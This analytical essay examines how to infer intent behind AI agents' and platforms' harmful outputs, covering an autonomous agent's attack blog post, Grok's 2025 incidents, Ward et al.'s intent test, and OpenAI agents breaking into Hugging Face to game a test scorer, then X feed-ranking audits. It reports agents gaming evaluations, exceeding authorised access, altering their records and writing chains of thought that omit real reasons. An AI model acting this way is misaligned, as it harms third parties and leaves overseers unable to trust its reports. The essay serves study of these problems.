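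These clues make it very unlikely that a person wrote the attack unaided, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a person ordered it. An operator could have typed "write a post attacking him", and the agent would have produced the same text at the same speed. Shambaugh told the interviewer that nobody could have directed the agent throughout the 59-hour stretch, but that somebody could have done so during the hour or two the attack took.

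### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and, according to The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, blog about its work and manage its own reminders, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

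The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the bad reception only by telling the agent to act more professionally. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but as written the sentence contradicts the denial.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and support free speech. It also said "Don't be an asshole." Nothing in it mentioned Shambaugh or asked for attacks on anyone. The file helps explain the attack, because an agent with these instructions might well treat a rejection as intimidation. But it doesn't settle whether the agent was rogue, since the attack seems to follow the instruction to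 push back while breaking the one about not being an asshole, and "respond how you want" authorises almost anything.

It isn't clear who wrote the file. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. If the agent added them, its combative character was partly emergent. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of careless instructions, even though nobody ordered it.

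Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no autonomous agent, only a person posing as one. To support the last possibility, he cited Li's study as showing that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. But Li's 54.8% is the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing, not a share of activity, and it doesn't show that anyone was posing as a bot.

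The 5% seems reasonable given the speed and the 59 hours. The division between 75% and 20% is much less secure because it relies heavily on the operator's own account, though there is some other evidence for it. The agent had written on GitHub that corrective guidance came only after the incident, and it apologised and attacked nobody else, which is not how a troll would usually behave. The operator's statement was also full of spelling mistakes and used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests two different writers. This difference in style helps to show that the agent was real, but not that it chose its target.

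Several things remain unverified. Nobody has publicly identified the operator, who had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. Shambaugh had no record of the messages between operator and agent, only of the agent's actions on GitHub. The agent's copy of its SOUL.md matched the operator's but lacked the last several lines, and the operator could have invented the whole file. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. A complete message log and a dated history of the file would probably resolve most of these questions, but only if someone other than the operator could confirm they were genuine.

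### What Grok's instructions revealed

Two 2025 incidents with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, show how much an agent's written instructions can add to the evidence from its posts. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. On 8 July, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Judging from the posts alone, the cause of either episode might have been Grok's training, users provoking it, a hacker or someone at xAI with a political aim.

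xAI gave quite different explanations for the two. After the May incident, it said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and that the change directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. On that account a person chose the subject, so the manipulation was designed, although the company hadn't approved it. Grok was not a rogue agent in this case, because it was following the instructions it had been given. xAI's statement did not name the person responsible.

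In July, xAI blamed an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. They didn't mention Hitler, but when Grok replied to extremist posts, matching their tone meant producing more extremism. If xAI's explanation is right, the content was emergent and came from instructions written for a more ordinary purpose.

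xAI said it had found the responsible lines by changing the instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour. This is much stronger evidence than finding a suspicious-sounding line in a file. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after the May incident, and in July many observers blamed a published line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI's own tests pointed to other lines. Published instructions can therefore mislead outsiders unless they include everything the system was using at the time.

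Both explanations came from a company with a reputation to protect, and outsiders could not repeat its tests on the system as it had been running. Even MJ Rathbun's operator might struggle to run such a test, because it would require the version of SOUL.md in use on the day of the attack, whatever the agent had stored in its memory by then, and whichever model was generating its responses.

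## Working out what an agent was trying to do

xAI identified the instructions behind Grok's July posts by changing them and watching what Grok did. Investigators can use the same approach to work out an agent's aim, even if nobody gave it one. Posts alone often leave the aim open. An agent that keeps attacking councillors might be after replies or might be trying to get the councillors voted out, and it could write much the same posts either way.

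### Intent as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intent that doesn't require an agent to have a humanlike mind. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

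The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues note that lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. An agent may have known that it would cause some harm without intending it in the narrow sense.

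Steps toward an aim also count as intended. If residents were certain to trust the agent anyway, it wouldn't need to lie about being a nurse, so it intends to win their trust.

Agents can also have several reasons at once, which makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose a student considers breaking into a school office that holds the marking scheme and the model answers for an exam. Each is worth 4 points to her, and the risk takes away 3. If a friend has already given her the marking scheme, she still gains 4 − 3 = 1 by breaking in for the answers, and the same is true if she has the answers and needs the marking scheme. Someone who tested one reason at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but she would stay at home if she already had both. Ward and colleagues deal with this by letting an agent intend a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would have been enough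 to change its choice.

### From the definition to a test

Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does.

They apply this to software trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the player instead, the software carried on to the end of the level. It was only trying to reach the end, although in training it had seemed to be trying to get the coin. Software trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

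The test also works on language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

An investigator can also do the reverse and remove the action's benefit, as in the behavioural test discussed earlier. For the agent that attacked councillors, useful reruns might look like this:

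| Change in the rerun | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the operator asks for posts about library opening hours | The agent still attacks councillors | The attacks didn't depend on the hospital campaign |
| Reward: polite posts now draw as many replies as attacks | The attacks stop | It attacked councillors to get replies |
| Opportunity: it can no longer open extra accounts | It looks for other ways to reach more people | It wanted the accounts for their reach |

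One rerun proves little, because a language model can respond differently each time. Suppose the agent attacks councillors in 60 of 100 ordinary runs, but in only 15 of 100 runs where polite posts get as many replies. To conclude that it attacked them to get replies, the investigator also needs a control in which only some irrelevant wording changes, since small changes to a prompt can affect a model's behaviour. If attacks fall to 20 in 100 in the control, replies explain very little of the drop.

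Ward and colleagues give an example in which their own test for intention misleads. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more plausibly refused because the added sentence named the explosive, and it either hadn't recognised the instructions before or now gave more weight to avoiding harm, than because it had intended to teach the user. A naive reading of the test would still suggest that intention, because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the outcome was guaranteed. A rerun should change only one thing, which is hard to be sure of with language models.

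### The first guess about the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which serves as the answer.

OpenAI said the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face had the solutions. The natural conclusion was that they were trying to steal the answer key.

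The evidence from Hugging Face fitted this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company found that the only customer assets the agents had accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, stored in five datasets. But an agent that wanted to know how the test was marked might have opened the same files, hoping to see what the scorer accepted. An agent with either motive would be expected to open these files, so the access gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

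### What the transcripts added

Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 1,200 agents had set up a message board without permission, and OpenAI gave the investigators its contents, more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers.

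These records showed that, within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Most of them didn't join the attack until about two days later. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. Because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's programs can't be solved that way, many agents began looking for a way to fool the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

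This comes close to the test that Ward and colleagues describe, although nobody planned it as a test. The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they could already get the flags another way, so wanting the flags can't by itself explain the attack. They might still have wanted worked solutions that would look legitimate to the scorer. That is less likely for the many agents that were already confident their task had no legitimate solution.

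The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. OpenAI hadn't set up one that did, so the agents could apparently have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Someone who knew how the test was scored, but hadn't seen the agents' reasoning, would have struggled to explain why they kept going. This is why Ward and colleagues make intent depend on what an agent believes, even when that belief is mistaken.

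### How firmly the new motive replaced the old one

To estimate how common each motive was, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It recorded every reason each agent gave:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
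| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other attempts, so the first guess had some basis but was incomplete. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons (97 + 89 − 100). These reasons also overlap, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

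These figures are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may have had different reasons from those that started the attack. And many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, only a general hope of finding something useful to share.

The behaviour of one leading coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, offers another partial check. Its stated reason for the attack was that Hugging Face's systems might also be running the programs used in the test. The agents it asked to investigate found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if that reason was the real one. But its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

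OpenAI's later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That is a judgement about what the models were authorised to do, and it would be true whether they were trying to get answers or information about the scorer.

### What public posts leave out

The researchers who studied the German wiki had only its public records, so they could show what the posts were useful for, but not what each agent believed or which alternatives it considered.

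The Hugging Face investigation shows how easily someone in that position could be mistaken. Wijk and colleagues found the board's messages hard to understand without the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. At first they took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They were also unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent until they could trace messages to transcripts. The wiki researchers were unsure about this too, but had no transcripts to check. An outsider who suspects that an agent is running a social media account usually won't have them either.

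### Limits of the investigation

The investigators' evidence changed a lot between visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and later analysis suggested that they covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the board. Wijk and colleagues then linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection.

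Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record, apparently as small tests, and the investigators can't rule out changes they didn't notice.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for three people. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code was misleadingly innocent. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign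 that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased many others. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

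These problems give little reason to return to the answer-key theory, because the investigators could trace through many separate transcripts how the agents discovered the flags and later tried to fool the scorer. The problems matter more for the more precise claims, such as the figures of 60 and 30.

### Whether chains of thought give the real reasons

The evidence about motive depends heavily on agents' chains of thought, which may not show what influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

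Those models are old, so the percentages can't be applied to the Hugging Face agents. But the results show that a chain of thought can look complete while leaving out a reason that mattered.

A model can follow a hint without much reasoning, however, and it would have more trouble planning a long break-in that way. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was so hard that they had to reason in writing. Chains of thought should therefore be better evidence of an agent's plan than of why it preferred that plan to another. The claim that the agents were trying to fool a scorer is about their plans, and their messages and actions also support it. A claim about which of two reasons was the main one relies more on the agents' own accounts.

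The Hugging Face agents were candid. One wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the test's own server, not Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. This is encouraging, but a model that had learned in training to leave something out might not write about doing so.

The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning. The investigators aren't sure why, but they mention that it could be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. This policy is sensible, because a model that loses reward for admitting to cheating might learn to stop admitting it without learning to stop cheating. The policy will also matter more now, since OpenAI lists greater use of chain-of-thought monitoring among its responses to the incident.

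### The lesson from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, and compares it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some researchers took a few striking episodes as evidence that chimpanzees could form sentences, but later analysis of recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that his teachers had prompted many of his signs. The paper argues that work on scheming has similar weaknesses, including reliance on anecdotes, missing controls and language that attributes humanlike beliefs and desires to models.

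The 2026 evidence addresses the complaint about anecdotes fairly well. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, so they can report what agents rarely did as well as what they did. For example, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Nobody had asked the agents to misbehave, although OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

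Other findings are still anecdotes. In one case, an agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, using an email account it had reached through a hacked system. It asked the board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). This restraint is interesting in an agent that was taking part in a hacking campaign, but one case doesn't show that these agents were generally reluctant to manipulate people, and other agents described malicious files in misleading terms.

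The complaint about language is still partly justified. Wijk and colleagues write of agents' excitement and altruism, and some agents did risk failing their own tasks to get information for others. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. The investigators also report a researcher's remark that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. "Altruism" fairly describes what the agents wrote, but it doesn't yet explain why they helped. A rerun could help here too, by giving the same requests to agents that still expected to pass.

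The biggest remaining weakness is that the investigators had an unusually detailed record of one incident but no controls to compare it with. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run it. Their remit also didn't cover how the agents would have behaved in different circumstances.

A controlled test could give four groups of agents the same tasks in a sealed imitation of Hugging Face. The first group would start with the scorer's code, the second with the solutions and records of earlier attempts, the third with both, and the fourth with neither. If most agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the first group should attack much less often than the fourth. If both reasons mattered, as in the example of the student, perhaps only the third group would attack much less often. OpenAI would have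 to restore the research model to run this test properly. Outsiders could try it with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for ExploitGym. If the model refused to attack anything, the test wouldn't help explain why the others did.

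## Telling a platform's design from a side effect of optimisation

Only a platform can properly rerun its own feed, just as only OpenAI could properly rerun the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Without being able to do that, outsiders who suspect a company of biasing its feed on purpose may be able to show that the ranking favours certain posts, but not that anyone at the company knew this or wanted it.

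The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to get.

| Evidence | Effect | Knowledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the feed shows an account with a known history | No | No |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw | No | No |
| Randomised feed experiments | How the ranking changes what people see and think | Only if the company ran the experiment or read the results | No |
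| Published code | Which rules exist, but rarely how much they matter | What the company set out to measure | Sometimes, if a rule singles out an account or group |
| Change logs and internal experiments | What a particular change did | Yes, often with a date | Sometimes, if staff recorded a reason |
| Internal messages | Rarely | Yes | Often the best evidence there is |

### What outsiders can collect

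Researchers can audit a feed by opening test accounts, choosing who each one follows and recording what the platform shows it. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, did this on X before the 2024 US election. About half the posts in X's timelines came from accounts the user didn't follow. According to Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, the audit used 120 test accounts and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from these recommendations.

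A test account has no preferences of its own, but other people's preferences can still explain what it sees. X may show a new account whatever has held existing users' attention, so a political lean in the account's feed might just reflect who those users are.

Data from real users avoid some of this problem. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023 to see which accounts gained exposure when ranking replaced chronological order. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. News organisations such as the Associated Press and The New York Times were among those that lost the most.

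The right-leaning accounts' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how accounts behaved, whether they were verified, and whether Elon Musk had recently replied to them or shared their posts. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets stirred up conflict, compared with 22% for a left-leaning account and 12% for a neutral one. This suggests that the ranking promoted accounts more for provocation and Musk's attention than for conservative opinions. However, left-leaning accounts still lost some exposure compared with neutral ones, so some political difference remained.

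Adjusting for Musk's attention could also hide a deliberate choice. If the company had promoted accounts because Musk replied to them, the adjustment would count the effect of that promotion as an innocent effect of his attention. Alternatively, Musk may have replied to accounts because their posts were already spreading. Efstratiou and colleagues acknowledge that their findings aren't necessarily causal.

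### Twitter's experiment on itself

Twitter had much better data than any outsider. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed. The study covered tweets from April to August 2020 by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries.

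Their measure, amplification, is how much more likely people with the ranked feed were than people without it to see at least one tweet from a given group. An amplification of 0% means both were equally likely to see one, and 100% means people with the ranked feed were twice as likely. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had higher amplification than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

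When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, though, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and each politician reaches 10 people on the chronological feed and 20 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. On the chronological feed, no one sees both of a party's politicians, so each party reaches 20 people. If the ranked feed shows both left-wing politicians to the same 20 people, their party still reaches 20, an amplification of 0%. If it shows the two right-wing politicians to different people, their party reaches 40, an amplification of 100%. Claiming that Twitter favoured individual right-wing politicians would therefore go beyond the evidence, which is about parties' combined reach.

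The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which counts against the idea that it simply favoured extremes. The comparison with the chronological feed probably understates the ranking's effects, because people on that feed still saw posts others had found through the ranked one.

The study didn't identify the cause of the gap, though it suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain it. Unusually, the study also shows that the company knew about the gap by October 2021 at the latest, because Twitter's own staff did most of the research. Nothing in the study suggests that Twitter wanted to help right-wing parties.

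### The 2023 experiment on X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without X's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study.

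About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), a small but statistically significant effect. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

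Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Among roughly 3,750 people who started on the ranked feed, those who moved to the chronological feed kept much the same opinions. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram had the same result.

Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the asymmetry. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and the accounts people follow stay in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in the feeds of those who hadn't. Many people already using the ranked feed had presumably followed such accounts long before the study began. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have responded differently because they differed from the rest in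 ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### How a neutral rule can tilt a feed

This experiment shows that X's ranking affected people's opinions. It doesn't show that X built its feed to move people to the right, even though Musk endorsed Trump a year later, because a ranking can affect opinions without anyone intending it to.

Liberal news outlets supplied 8.5% of posts in the chronological feed and 3.7% in the ranked feed. For conservative outlets, the figures were 3.2% and 1.3%. The ranking cut both shares by a similar proportion, 56% for liberal outlets and 59% for conservative ones. But liberal outlets started with a larger share, so they lost nearly 5 percentage points while conservative outlets lost about 2. A rule that demoted posts with links, to keep people from leaving the site, might have this result even if its author had never thought about politics.

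A manager who disliked liberal newspapers could also have ordered the cut, and participants would have seen the same feed, so we can't tell from the data whether the cut was deliberate or a side effect of optimisation.

The ranked feed also favoured popular posts. Posts in it averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists were better at provoking responses, ordinary engagement ranking would have promoted them. Activists on both sides gained, and liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds.

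Twitter's own experiment had found a lean towards the right in 2020, under different owners. The two studies measured different things, but the earlier result makes it less likely that Musk's politics explain the whole effect. Somebody at X could still have added to the existing lean later.

### What published code can prove

Code can reveal purpose if it contains a rule for a particular account or group. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, looked for such rules in the about 615,000 lines of code X released in September 2025, which are separate from the rewritten code it began publishing in January 2026. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards, tracing where each step's inputs came from. In 13 places they reached something X had not released, such as a model or a setting.

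The code's history contains a clear example of design. In 2023, if an author paid for a blue checkmark, the code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Somebody had to write those numbers, so the advantage wasn't a side effect of learning from clicks. By 2025, the multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still received an author's verification status, but outsiders can't tell whether that raised or lowered a post's score.

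Yet Efstratiou and colleagues, using data from a few weeks before the first release, found that paid verification made no significant difference to how many participants an account reached. The company may have added the multipliers after February, or the multipliers may have offset lower interest in verified accounts' posts. Either way, a rule in the code proves that someone made a decision, but not that the decision had a noticeable effect.

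Code can also show what a company could have known. The code X released could label each post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The code could also count how many posts of each kind it had served to each user, though this was off by default. If X turned the counting on, it had a running record of its feed's political balance. That would be evidence that X knew about the balance, but many companies measure things they don't intend to change.

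A release like this is easy to misread. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings referenced only in abandoned code, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who didn't check which code was still in use might have accused X of using a filter that the 2025 system never ran.

Amnesty International (2025) went much further, concluding from X's published code that the algorithm's design had played a central role in spreading false stories that fuelled the racist riots in Britain in 2024. The large weight the code gives to replies is evidence that X rewarded heated exchanges. But how large a role the design played depends on how far the same stories would have spread under another ranking, and nobody can determine that from the code.

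X's public history is also too sparse to date most changes. Musk said in March 2023 that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but by the time of the audit the repository had received only two substantial updates. The company's internal change log would be far more useful, because such logs usually record who made each change, when and why.

### The boost to Musk's posts in February 2023

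In one case, journalists obtained something close to that record. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk and President Biden both tweeted support for the same team in the 2023 Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. At 2:36 the next morning, Musk's cousin James posted an urgent message on the company's internal chat, asking engineers to help with an "issue with engagement across the platform".

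About 80 people worked on the problem. Musk's deputies had told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it. By Monday afternoon the company had deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them from the rule that stops one account from filling the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to Musk.

The engineers had considered innocent reasons for Musk's low figures. Many people had blocked or muted him, and some internal estimates suggested that his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. There may have been a real fault, but a repair would have corrected it for every affected account, whereas this change benefited only Musk's.

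Platformer relied on documents and unnamed sources, so its account needs other support. Musk supplied some when he posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter", and promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. The data that Efstratiou and colleagues used, which cover 11 to 27 February, also fit Platformer's account. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched participants and in the ranked feeds of 179, a gain of 85. The next largest gain was 39, and Biden's official account lost 6. Ordinary ranking might have favoured such a popular account anyway, so these figures alone would prove little. Together with the reported code and the reason for it, they make a strong case that Musk's extra reach was designed.

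This evidence supports only the claim that Musk wanted more people to see his posts. Platformer didn't report that he asked engineers to favour a party, although promoting a politically active owner's posts can have political effects.

### The jump in July 2024

No comparable message has surfaced for the second suspected boost. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024. They found a structural break around 13 July, the day he endorsed Trump. Views of his posts rose by 138% afterwards, compared with 57% for the other accounts. Likes on his posts rose by 186%, compared with 130% for the others.

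Iyer (2024) explains in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the researchers dated the change using a method called CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far each figure lies above or below the average for the whole period. The total falls while figures are below average and climbs after a lasting jump, so its turning point marks when the jump began. The method can't show what caused the jump.

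The researchers then compared Musk's rise with that of the other accounts and found that his posts had gained about 6.4 million extra views each. This figure overstates the gap between them. If 6.4 million is a 138% increase, his posts had averaged about 4.6 million views before the break. Had they grown by the same 57% as everyone else's, they would have gained about 2.6 million views anyway. The remaining gain of about 3.8 million views per post is still large and has to be explained.

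13 July was also the day somebody tried to assassinate Trump. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the researchers' paper never mentions this. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Biden withdrew from the race the following weekend. There are at least five explanations for the jump, and they can overlap:

| Explanation | What else it predicts | Record that would test it |
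|---|---|---|
| The news brought more people to X | Political accounts of all kinds rise, then fall back when the news does | Daily visits and searches |
| People became more interested in Musk | More of them look him up or open his profile | Visits to his profile that didn't start from the feed |
| The ranking learned from a burst of interest | Other accounts with similar bursts also keep some of their gains | The model's predictions before and after |
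| X changed its ranking for everyone | Accounts that have nothing to do with politics shift on the same day | The internal change log |
| X boosted Musk | His posts rank higher than others with the same predicted engagement | A rule or setting that applies to his account |

The published percentages imply that likes per view rose by roughly 20% for Musk's posts (2.86 / 2.38 = 1.20) and 46% for the other accounts (2.30 / 1.57). The rise for Musk suggests that people were more interested in his posts, because likes per view would have stayed level or fallen if X had only shown them to more people who were no keener on them than before. The smaller rise than for other accounts suggests that his posts may also have reached many people who cared less about them, either because X pushed them or because his endorsement had made him interesting to a wider public. This check relies on averages, so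 the researchers would need to repeat it post by post.

The evidence for a boost to Republicans in general is weaker. The Republican accounts gained about 950,000 more views per post than the Democratic ones, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. The comparison included only five accounts on each side. Pixel Envy notes that the Democrats were all lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Commentators may well gain more from a dramatic news story than senators do.

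Outsiders couldn't check the code for a matching change either, because X hadn't updated its public repository since July 2023. Graham and Andrejevic say nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems, and X didn't answer a request for comment. Musk had reportedly ordered a boost in February 2023, which makes a second one easier to believe. But the break would be likely after such a dramatic week even if nobody at X had changed anything, so it only slightly strengthens that suspicion.

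### Documents that prove what a company knew

Internal documents often prove that a company knew about an effect, even when they don't show whether it intended that effect. Facebook's are the best-known example. By the end of 2019, BuzzFeed and several political parties had complained to the company about its engagement weights, and its own staff had proposed changing them, so it had been warned. But it might have kept the weights because it feared losing activity, rather than because it wanted people to be angry.

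The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that a 2018 internal presentation had warned that Facebook's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. Facebook replied that it had learned a great deal since then and had changed its products, but it did not dispute that it had received the warning.

Documents can also be ambiguous about what a company had learned. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists a large collection of the company's internal research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems, and that the research had also found benefits. The correction changes the estimated size of the harm, but on either reading the company had evidence that its product was making some girls feel worse.

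American juries began to weigh documents of this kind in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta (Facebook's parent company) and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children.

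Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, rejected the verdicts and said they would appeal. Meta argued that nobody can blame a teenager's mental health on a single app, and Google argued that YouTube isn't a social network.

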